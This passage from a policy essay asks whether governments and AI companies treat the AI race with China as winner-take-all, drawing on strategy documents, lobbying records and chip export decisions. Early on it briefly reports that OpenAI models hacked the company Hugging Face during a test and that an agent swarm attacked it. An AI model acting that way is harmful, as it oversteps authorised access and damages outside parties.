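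Amodei has kept to this position as policy has changed. At a conference in September 2025, after the Trump administration had moved to let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue, he said that America was "mortgaging our future as a country" (Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025)). In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that democracies should use AI for defence in every way that doesn't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he ruled out mass surveillance and propaganda at home but wanted democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". His concern about safety would be unlikely to reassure a Chinese official who read that passage.

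### A slower race

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies, a number that later passed 1,200, published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the American government. The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) said that the companies might be close to automating AI research, that AI might then advance faster than people could understand or control it, and that "each company—and country" was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down together.

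The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei, four other Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among those who signed a letter that did not ask anyone to slow down yet. It also shows that the signatories disagreed about a good deal. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to panic in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the laboratories to start designing the tools themselves. The letter's statement contains nothing about China or about what a winner would gain. It mentions competition only as the reason nobody slows down, so people who disagree completely about what winning would bring could sign it.

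Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research that summer, and that a more capable swarm of agents that behaved like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that each company first give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of improvement, with help from their governments where competition law gets in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

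Amodei still says that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", in a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). He argues that Chinese projects would either risk losing control of their AI or, if they avoided that, be able to dominate the democracies militarily, for example with drones. The democracies could therefore slow down only by as much as they are ahead. On this view, if American companies had an eight-month lead, they would have eight months to spend on safety, and every chip restriction that held China back would give them more. Aschenbrenner made a similar argument in 2024 about using a comfortable lead.

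So the essay keeps the belief that losing would be disastrous and asks for a slower pace anyway. These are consistent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show why with a small table of invented payoffs for two rivals. If neither races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other side does, each does better by racing (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 0), and so they both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A person can believe that the loser gets 0 and for that very reason want inspectors and agreements, since they are the only way for both sides to reach 3. (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't think these are the true payoffs. They present them as what advocates of racing believe.)

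Amodei has become less confident that winning is enough. In 2024 he saw a lead for the democracies as the main thing to secure. In 2026 he thinks the side in the lead could also meet with disaster, and he wants to give up some of that lead to avoid it.

Bauschard agrees that America can't simply stop, but he argues that Amodei contradicts himself in the essay by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that China's AI will be an obedient tool of the state. This isn't quite fair, because the passage Bauschard quotes covers both cases. His question about what China would be leading in is harder to answer. Drones need minerals, factories, trained engineers and supply lines, and a country can have the best model in September and fall behind in October. When Amodei mentions drones, he doesn't say how large a lead in models would have to be, or how long it would have to last, to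 decide a war.

China's state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

Amodei's competitors were friendlier. Altman said that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, and that OpenAI would let in evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less keen, implying that the industry had no need to slow down together and pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. The reported replies are about speed and inspection, and give no sign that Altman or Musk now thinks it would matter less if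 China came first. Trump, who dismissed Amodei's idea, said outright that it would matter a great deal.

### What the companies gain

Transformer's article is based on a paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell about how the technology industry promoted the China-race argument in Washington. The researchers traced the argument through newspaper advertisements, essays, white papers, congressional hearings and submissions to the government, and compared it with the policies and contracts the speakers wanted. The article also draws on interviews with China specialists. It is a history rather than a statistical study, so it can show that companies used the argument when it helped them, but not how differently Washington would have acted without it.

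Some of the examples are awkward for the speakers. Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square in 2016, when Facebook was courting the Chinese government. Two years later, while testifying to the Senate about a scandal over Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this "was just being used as a sales pitch".

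The argument has been useful against many kinds of law. AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, lists a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund that raised over $100 million. It supports candidates who favour the industry and opposes policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority".

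OpenAI used the argument most thoroughly in March 2025, when the White House invited comments on its planned AI strategy. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission, with at least one in every policy proposal. The company gave competition with China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and let AI companies train their models on copyrighted work. If Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones could not, OpenAI wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". This suggested that a copyright ruling could end the race, whereas Aschenbrenner expects it to end with superintelligence.

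Anthropic and Google also described AI as a contest in their submissions, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). But companies that describe AI this way hope to gain different things by doing so.

| Company | What it says would help America win | Where its money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Keeping the best chips from China | AI models, which compete with Chinese ones |
| Nvidia | Selling American technology to the world | Chips |
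| OpenAI | More data centres, more AI in government, freedom to train on copyrighted work | AI models |
| Scale AI | Faster military use of AI | Data and AI services, including for the Pentagon |
| Andreessen Horowitz | No law like SB 1047 | Shares in technology companies |

Each company concluded that America's victory required what was good for its own sales, which would be odd if they had all reasoned from the same facts about China without regard to their business. Nvidia and Anthropic can't both be right about chips. Lisa Su, the head of the chip company AMD, took a middle position at the same conference as Amodei. She accepted controls on the most advanced chips but wanted to get American technology, which AMD sells, "out into the world".

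Government officials and policy pundits, as well as companies, have promoted the idea of an AI race. Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's judgement that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance was almost entirely constructed and promoted by "US-associated actors", a term that includes officials and think tanks. He is also one of the researchers behind the lobbying paper, so his judgement is not independent confirmation. He and Heeks reviewed the academic and policy literature on an "AI cold war" and found that the main drivers were state actors and policy pundits who see AI as crucial to national security. They list commercial interest as one of the critics' points. *Transformer*'s history partly supports them. In 2019 the US defence secretary urged technology companies to work with the military. Under Biden, officials and researchers who had worried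 about AGI for years and weren't selling anything spread the idea that the first country to reach AGI would keep its dominance.

Some of those researchers worked at organisations funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to Anthropic. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also *Transformer*'s main funder, as the article discloses, so critics of the race story have financial backers too.

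### Interested witnesses

If a claim benefits the speaker, that is a reason to give his word less weight and look for other evidence, but it doesn't show that the claim is false or that he is lying. A company that sells fire doors benefits from saying that fires kill people, and the claim is true. With AI, the belief may come before the financial interest. Somebody who believes that AI will decide the fate of the world has an excellent reason to work on it, and may become rich as a result. Transformer accepts that some advocates of the race are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

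One test of sincerity is whether speakers have risked anything on what they claim to believe. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after he published, and it now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, invested mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. This is decent evidence that he believes his forecast of a building boom. It is little evidence of his view of China, since the fund would profit from American data centres whether or not the free world's survival depended on them.

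Amodei's case is more mixed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for a slower race, Anthropic was winning the commercial one and preparing to sell its shares to the public. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage". Chip controls also hurt DeepSeek, which he described to ChinaTalk as a new competitor. On the other hand, Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership in September 2025, and one of its executives told the *Financial Times* that this would cost it low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. A company that used the threat from China only as a pretext could have kept that revenue. But the ban also makes it a little harder for Chinese developers to copy Anthropic's models, so it is weaker evidence of sincerity than the lost revenue suggests.

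## How do strategy documents state the stakes?

Strategy documents take longer to write than speeches and are harder for governments to disown, because several ministries usually argue over the wording and thousands of officials then have to carry out the plan or fit their budget requests to it. But the writers also know that foreign governments will read them. A strategy is therefore better evidence than a speech of what a government has agreed to do, though only slightly better evidence of what its leaders privately believe.

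These documents also differ in legal force. An American executive order binds federal agencies, while a commission that advises Congress can only make recommendations.

### China's plans

China's cabinet, the State Council, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, six weeks before Putin's lesson in Yaroslavl. China Justice Observer's *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence (2017)* (2017) classes it as government policy that applies nationwide. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council wrote that "AI has become a new focus of international competition." It added that the major developed countries were trying to seize the initiative, and that China had to seize it too for the sake of its competitiveness and national security.

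The State Council aimed for China to match the most advanced countries in AI by 2020, lead the world in some areas of AI by 2025, and be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. It also aimed for the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan in 2020 and a trillion in 2030.

This is plainly an ambition to come first, and the State Council twice mentioned building a "first-mover advantage". But little in these goals requires other countries to lose. Being the main centre of innovation in 2030 would not stop a rival from taking over in 2035, and a trillion-yuan industry would be worth as much to China even if American companies grew faster. The State Council also openly listed what China lacked, including basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

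By August 2025, China's State Council had begun to measure success by how widely AI was used. Its "AI Plus" opinions instruct provinces and ministries to bring AI into nearly every part of the economy and daily life. According to the translation in CSET's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The target is vague. The State Council's examples of smart devices include phones, cars and home appliances, so China could get a long way towards 90% simply because people replace their old phones. Still, the target is for use, so China could meet it with models a year behind the American ones.

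The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 has much the same emphasis. China's legislature approved it in March 2026, according to the *China Bulletin* (2026) of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). The plan sets priorities for government work on subjects ranging from grain silos to asteroid defence. EUCLERA's English version, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, says China will "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications". China Electronics News (2026), a trade paper, wrote in August 2026 that global competition in AI had moved from technical performance alone to a contest between whole industrial ecosystems. It said a better ecosystem was necessary for winning the initiative, and admitted that China was still catching up in some technologies and short of computing power.

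Some coverage has made the plan sound more like a crash programme for AI than it is. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that China is pledging "extraordinary measures" to become a global leader in AI, quantum technology and other fields. In EUCLERA's translation, the chapter on key technologies promises "unconventional measures" for a list that includes chips, machine tools, basic software and advanced materials. The next passage covers AI, along with quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy, and promises only to strengthen "strategic technology deployment". Better chips would help Chinese AI, but the urgent language is about what the planners call weak links in supply chains. This suggests that they worry more about foreigners cutting off supplies than about who builds the best model.

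The planners do not name the United States in their survey of the world, but most readers will take "hegemony and power politics" as a reference to it. They describe rivalry between major countries as "more intricate and intense than ever" and want China to secure the strategic initiative in it. MIT FutureTech found that many researchers nonetheless noticed a new confidence. One of them, Meicen Sun, recalled that five years earlier the mood among Chinese science policymakers had been "we don't want to be too far behind the US".

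The plan is blunter on military matters. China will "fast-track the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces" and the means to counter them. Janes, the defence publisher, interprets this as prioritising "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI, autonomous systems and networked information. But the stated aim is still to keep the initiative and shape the situation, and nothing in the plan suggests that AI would settle a war before it began.

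China wrote its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) for a foreign audience and released it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Its statement of the stakes is nearly the opposite of a winner-take-all claim: "only through global solidarity can we fully unleash the potential of AI". The nonbinding plan calls on "all parties" to share infrastructure and open-source software, help poorer countries, and agree on technical standards through international bodies.

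*China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), from ANSI, which coordinates American technical standards, interprets the plan as a sign of China's ambition to shape AI governance as technological competition intensifies. A country that helps to write standards gains influence even if everyone benefits from them. If Washington acted on the plan's call to "reduce and remove technology barriers", China would gain access to chips that the United States now restricts.

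In July 2026 China's main planning agency and other departments issued another plan for international cooperation on AI. It covers eight areas, including data, access to computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

Beijing also uses this language with domestic audiences. The State Council called AI "an international public good" in the AI Plus opinions, which it addressed to China's provinces, and Xi had earlier described AI the same way to the Politburo. The five-year plan also proposes a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

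### Half a sentence on general AI

China's five-year plan says, in EUCLERA's translation, that the country will encourage several kinds of AI "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes "general AI" to mean AGI. It points out that the planners spent "less than half a sentence in a 140-page document" on what might be the most important invention in history, and concludes that they probably did not understand AGI.

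Commenters on the post disputed the translation. One pointed out that the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, has appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and argued that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" is a better translation. That would mean AI that can do many kinds of task, as today's chatbots arguably can, rather than AI that matches people at nearly all of them. Another comment was that a five-year plan matters more than the earlier documents because its priorities usually affect which officials get promoted.

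The surrounding text supports the modest reading. The clause follows a list that includes AI agents, robots and swarms, and the next sentence is about letting valuable applications drive model development. The planners also want to build "a brain-inspired general intelligence system", but they put it under brain science, in the same item as new treatments for brain diseases. They would probably have put it elsewhere if they thought it would decide who dominates the world.

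On the other hand, a government with a serious AGI project might well leave it out of a public plan. The plan also provides for feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters", which anyone trying to build AGI with current methods would want. So Beijing may be trying to reach AGI first, but it has not said so.

### From competition to dominance in Washington

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired. In their final report, in March 2021, the commissioners wrote that the United States had to win the AI competition, which was intensifying America's strategic competition with China. They thought China could overtake America as the world's leader in AI within a decade. They also wanted America to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking.

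But the commissioners rejected the idea of a race with one finish line. They wrote that AI was not a single breakthrough like the stealth bomber, and that the race for AI supremacy was "not like the space race to the moon".

The commission could only advise, but President Biden gave orders to federal agencies in his national security memorandum of October 2024. He warned that if the government did not act with "responsible speed", it risked "losing ground to strategic competitors", which implies that a country could fall behind and still compete. The public text does not name China. Biden told agencies both to use AI and to test advanced models for dangers.

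The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission went much further a month later when it recommended its Manhattan Project to Congress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the wording, in which the programme would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". The commission thus defined winning as acquiring AGI first. No president of any country had said anything so specific about AGI in public. But the commission only advises Congress, which was free to ignore the recommendation.

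The Trump administration included "Winning the Race" in the title of its July 2025 AI Action Plan. The plan opens by placing the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, as quoted in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026). The White House then claimed that whoever "has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits.

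The White House plan's phrase "global dominance" suggests that one country takes the whole prize, which does not quite match the plan's emphasis on a large ecosystem. A large ecosystem mostly means having many companies, developers and customers, and a country can lose it as gradually as it built it. Much of the plan is about diffusion. The White House wrote that slow adoption by large organisations, and not necessarily a shortage of good models, was holding America back. That passage would fit in a document from China's State Council. The plan names China as a rival, particularly in international standards bodies, and does not mention AGI.

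The White House also compared the contest to the space race, a comparison the commissioners had rejected four years earlier. Arbel and Tokson point out that the space race had a clear "flag-on-the-Moon moment" and that AI has none. A plan for spreading American technology around the world needs neither such a moment nor the space race comparison.

In his Genesis Mission order of November 2025, which binds the executive branch, Trump wrote that America was in a "race for global technology dominance" in AI and called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He seemed to be ordering the kind of project the commission had asked for a year earlier.

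Someone who read only the order's first paragraph would badly misjudge what the government was about to do. The order told the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in a platform on which AI could speed up research in fields such as materials, biotechnology and nuclear fusion. The department had 270 days to try to show a first version working on at least one problem. The order does not tell anyone to build AGI.

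### "Speed wins"

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, sent his department an AI strategy memorandum. Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying that military AI "is going to be a race" and that "therefore speed wins". Hegseth wanted the military to use the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. By that standard, an army wins by adopting AI quickly, whether or not its country developed it first. He also expected the race to continue for the foreseeable future, so an army would have to keep adopting new models quickly.

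The most alarming claim in Hegseth's memorandum is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Arbel and Tokson quote it with "between humans and AI" added in brackets after "alignment". AI researchers normally use the word this way, to mean that an AI system does what people intend. But in a large bureaucracy it can also mean that every office has agreed to a plan, and the sentence makes sense with either meaning.

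If Arbel and Tokson's reading is correct, the head of the world's most powerful military has told his staff that unreliable AI is less dangerous than delay. The other reading is that he was complaining about meetings. A contractor or Chinese analyst who has to guess which he meant will probably notice that "speed wins" supports the first reading at least as well as the second.

### Russia and Europe

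Putin signed Decree 490, which approved Russia's first national AI strategy, in October 2019. Less than five months earlier, he had said that anyone with a monopoly in AI would rule the world. The strategy aims only for Russia to join the leading countries in AI and become technologically independent and competitive. It warns that a few leading players were trying to dominate the world market, secure long-term advantages and keep others out. This slightly resembles Putin's claim about monopoly, but the danger is exclusion from a market rather than foreign rule. The strategy also discusses "strong" AI, which could solve varied problems as a person does, but treats it as a hard scientific problem and gives no date for achieving it.

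In February 2024 Putin revised the strategy to account for large generative models and restrictions by what Russia calls "unfriendly" states. The new version aims by 2030 to raise supercomputing power for AI from 0.073 exaflops to at least one (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second) and the share of citizens who trust AI from 55% to 80%. A state that expected to rule the world through AI seems unlikely to set a target for public trust in it.

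In November 2026, Putin proposed extending Russia's AI strategy to 2036 and adding a national action plan, TASS reports. He wanted to shift investment towards ready-made applications and presented AI as a way for Russia to cope with a worker shortage. AI can do the work of missing employees just as usefully even if the United States has better AI. The changes remain a proposal until Putin signs a new decree.

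The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 is similarly modest. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes the plan's commitment to becoming "a global leader in Artificial Intelligence". Several countries could each be "a global leader" at the same time, but they could not all achieve the "global dominance" sought in the American plan published three months later.

### The documents compared

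| Document | Who issued it | What force does it have? | Does it name a rival? | Does it speak of AGI? | What counts as winning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, AI plan, 2017 | State Council | National policy | No | Translators disagree | Becoming the main centre of innovation |
| China, Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Chinese government | None, it is an appeal | No | No | Shared benefits and agreed standards |
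| China, AI Plus opinions, August 2025 | State Council | Instruction to provinces and ministries | No | No | Wide adoption |
| China, five-year plan, 2026–2030 | Government, with the legislature's approval | Sets government priorities | No, but it condemns "hegemony" | One clause of disputed meaning | Industrial use, secure supply chains, stronger armed forces |
| US, AI commission's final report, March 2021 | Commission created by Congress | None, it is advice | China | In passing | Staying ahead in invention, chips and military use |
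| US, national security memorandum, October 2024 | Biden | Orders to agencies | No, only "strategic competitors" | No | Keeping the lead, with fast and safe adoption |
| US, recommendation to Congress, November 2024 | US-China commission | None, it is advice | China | Yes, as the goal | Acquiring AGI first |
| US, AI Action Plan, July 2025 | White House | Policy programme | China | No | The largest ecosystem, and so the standards |
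| US, Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Trump | Orders to agencies | No | No | Faster scientific discovery |
| US, Pentagon AI memorandum, January 2026 | Hegseth | Orders to the department | Only "adversaries" | No | The fastest military adoption |
| Russia, Decree 490, October 2019 | Putin | Presidential decree | No | As a scientific problem | Joining the leaders, independence |
| Russia, revision, February 2024 | Putin | Presidential decree | "Unfriendly" states | As a scientific problem | Adoption, independence |
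| Russia, extension to 2036, November 2026 | Putin | None yet | No | No | Wide adoption, Russian models |
| EU, AI Continent Action Plan, April 2025 | European Commission | Policy programme | Not as an adversary | In passing | Being one of the leaders |

The only recommendation that makes AGI the goal of the race came from a commission with no power to act on it. Orders mostly require officials to adopt AI, test it, buy it or connect it to something. This may be because the people who write orders know less about AGI than the commission did, or believe in it less. A more mundane explanation is that an order needs a task someone can start right away, and an agency can connect two supercomputers much more easily than it can achieve dominance.

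That probably also explains why most of the documents are more cautious than the speeches. Putin's decree does not mention ruling the world, and the American plans do not predict that China will enslave anyone. Of the four parts of a winner-take-all claim, nearly all the governments assert that the prize is large, but they say little about whether the lead would last. They set dates for their own targets but give no date for the end of the contest.

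The exceptions are mostly American and recent. In Paris, Vance described a mostly industrial prize, but five months later the White House opened its plan with "global dominance" and quoted Trump on the need for "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance. On the more natural reading, Hegseth's sentence on alignment is also harsher than anything Vance said about safety in Paris. The contrast is smaller in China, but the military chapters of the five-year plan are much more forthright than what Xi tells foreign audiences in Shanghai.

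Translation makes finer comparisons risky. In EUCLERA's English translation, China seeks "a dominant position of technological development", which closely resembles Washington's language. Translators usually render the Chinese phrase as "commanding heights", as DigiChina does for the same ambition in the 2017 plan. That phrase implies a great advantage over rivals, but not an end to the contest. A count of the word "dominance" in English versions would therefore partly reflect translators' habits.

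In *Talking AI into Being* (2022), Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared the stories about AI in the national strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. They found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive and appealed to international competition, but attached different national visions to the technology. They interpreted a small sample rather than counting coded sentences, so another reader might classify some passages differently. Their study also predates ChatGPT and the American plans that refer to dominance. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a newer article by Stefka Schmid and colleagues, *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* (2025), among works that challenge the story of an arms race. The distinction in their title is useful for reading these documents, since a government that wants 90% adoption and one that wants the fastest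 army may both say that they are competing in AI.

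## Do governments act as if they believed it?

A president can say that the winner of AI will rule the world without giving anything up. His spending, his bans and his sales to rivals are better evidence of his beliefs, but only if one decides beforehand what someone who believed the claim would do. Otherwise almost any decision about AI can be interpreted as a move in a race, including both Washington's restrictions on chips and Beijing's refusal of them.

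### What a believer would do

Under the dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, the first state with superintelligence could forcibly stop every other AI programme and so make its position permanent. A government that believed this, and expected it soon, would treat second place like defeat in a world war. It would deny its rival everything useful, including chips, chipmaking machines, rented computing power and skilled people. It would also spend as in wartime, use AI that it had not fully tested, and refuse to slow down for anyone. (At the height of the Second World War, the United States spent about two-fifths of its output on the military.)

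A government that believed the AI race was winner-take-all would not allow chip sales to its rival just for the money, even if they raised its chance of losing only slightly. Suppose that losing would cost America ten years of output, or about $300 trillion. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Even if America gained the whole $2.4 billion, the sales would be worth making only if they raised its chance of losing by less than 1 in 125,000. The ten-year figure is invented, but a loss of one year's output would still give a threshold of 1 in 12,500, and nobody can estimate the odds that finely. Such a government might still allow the sales if it thought they made America more likely to win, as Nvidia argues.

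These predictions apply only to a government that believes one winner will soon take the whole prize. A government that thought the prize was enormous but thirty years away might sensibly spend the time building chip factories. One that expected superintelligence to escape its makers' control would want to delay it.

### Chips for China

In October 2022, the Biden administration came close to the policy that a believer in winner-take-all AI would choose when it barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. US policy has changed direction several times since Trump returned to office.

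| Date | Decision | Does it fit a belief in a total prize? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden bars the most advanced AI chips | Yes |
| April 2025 | Trump halts sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to meet the American limits | Yes |
| July 2025 | Trump lets Nvidia resume H20 sales | No |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Trump allows approved Chinese companies to buy the H200, a much stronger chip | No |
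| June 2026 | Officials try to stop Chinese companies from buying banned chips through subsidiaries abroad | Yes |
| November 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts the rental of American chips to Chinese companies anywhere in the world | Yes |
| November 2026 | Trump says he would allow the Blackwell, which is stronger still, in two or three years | Only if nobody has won by then |

Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, describes the quiet reversal over the H20, which took three months.

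The US decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China is the hardest to reconcile with a belief that the winner of the AI race takes everything. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions. An American laboratory had to test the chips, Chinese buyers had to follow compliance procedures that included screening, the government charged a 25% tariff, and shipments to China could not exceed half the number that went to American customers for domestic use. These terms are reasonable for a trade that causes mild concern, but a government that thought such chips might decide its survival would not let its rival have half as many as its own customers.

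Reports in July 2026 still described the exports as minimal, though the $2.4 billion followed in the next quarter. In November, Trump told Fox News that Nvidia had not sold many and that the chips were "sort of semi-obsolete", according to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*. Older chips still matter, though, because a company can make up for their slowness by using more of them if it has enough electricity, which China does. Trump's policy makes sense if the aim is to stay a generation or two ahead of China, but it makes very little sense if reaching some amount of computing power lets somebody win for good.

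Still, the restrictions that remain are expensive. Huang has put China's AI market at $50 billion and called it "effectively closed to U.S. industry", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Nvidia's licensed sales were running at about $10 billion a year. If American companies could have won just half the market, the restrictions were costing them about $15 billion a year in sales. This is a costly signal that officials value a lead in AI, though Nvidia's shareholders bore much more of the cost than the officials did.

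The November 2026 rule on rented chips is stricter. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will give a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 760 H200s. Some of the largest Chinese companies have each bought about 10,000 H200s outright. The rule also requires licences to export certain advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

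Skilled people are another input. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which American technology companies use to hire foreign engineers. A government that believed its survival depended on winning the AI race would sooner subsidize this hiring than charge for it.

### Money and safety limits

Emily Feng estimates in NPR's *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?* (2026) that investment in data centres will reach about $1 trillion this fiscal year. This is roughly 3% of American output, and most of it is private money. The Pentagon's budget request for 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, largely drones and other vehicles. So the American government is not spending on AI as it would in a war. But it doesn't need to pay for what investors are already funding, so its modest spending is only weak evidence that it doubts the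 winner-take-all claim. Washington's response if investors cut back would be much stronger evidence of what it believes.

On safety, Trump has acted more like a believer in the winner-take-all claim. In September 2026 he said that the pace of AI progress did not worry him, but that America would be in "a very bad position" if it failed to win, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'It's going to be fine'* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* called his June order on AI and cybersecurity "largely toothless". The Commerce Department reviews the leading companies' best models before release, but the companies take part voluntarily.

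Trump may have another reason to refuse limits. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, people who have discussed AI with him in private think he fears that a slowdown would crash the markets and quickly push the economy into recession. Either that fear or a belief in a total prize would lead a president to refuse safety limits. The chip sales are better evidence because a president worried about the markets would be likely to approve them, but one who believed in a total prize would not.

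The US government has also left AI companies free to slow down, which it would be unlikely to do if it thought a few months could determine the course of the century. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in September 2026 that the company was considering slowing down.

### What officials say in private

Al Bayan also reports that Mark Zuckerberg and Huang told Trump the greater danger was that China would overtake America. The investor David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, intervened to weaken a May order that would have required safety reviews of new models. Others close to Trump want more caution. An industry source told the Los Angeles Times that "most of the administration is accelerationist" but that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was among the most worried about an uncontrolled intelligence explosion. The source was not sure that Trump understood the technology.

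*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael are wary of anything that might slow the companies down. But Scott Kupor, who helps lead Trump's AI task force, told Curi on the record that there was "no daylight" between the president and anyone else on the view that "we need to win."

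In these accounts, officials' private fears are more modest than the public slogans. Officials worry about losing the lead, about a recession, and about China breaking any agreement to slow down. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) sums up American thinking as a belief that the first nation to reach true superintelligence "wins everything", but does not attribute this belief to any particular official. These accounts are second-hand, and people who leak to reporters usually want to win an argument inside the government.

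### Why Washington's words and deeds differ

Trump's refusal to let Nvidia sell Blackwells is hard to explain if he doesn't believe his own claim that whoever wins AI wins. The company asked, its chief executive was a friend, and saying yes would have pleased the markets. Insincerity would still be the simplest explanation for the chip sales he has allowed.

Commercial pressure explains more of the government's behavior. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren said Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had put national security at risk for profit and asked "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang had resigned the month before over an affair with a woman whom the government was investigating for possible links to Chinese intelligence, then returned 11 days later at Trump's request.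 He testified that Trump had called him twice while he was out and that Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Nvidia clearly had influence with Trump, and used it to win permission to sell the H20 and H200 chips to China, but not the Blackwell.

A third explanation is that the government has no single belief. In The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three unnamed people say that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. BIS later issued the rule on rented chips. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and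 the National Security Council. Agencies do not usually say who directed them to issue a rule when they announce it. WilmerHale, a law firm, interprets the wording in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) as a sign of a split over whether to issue the rule at all.

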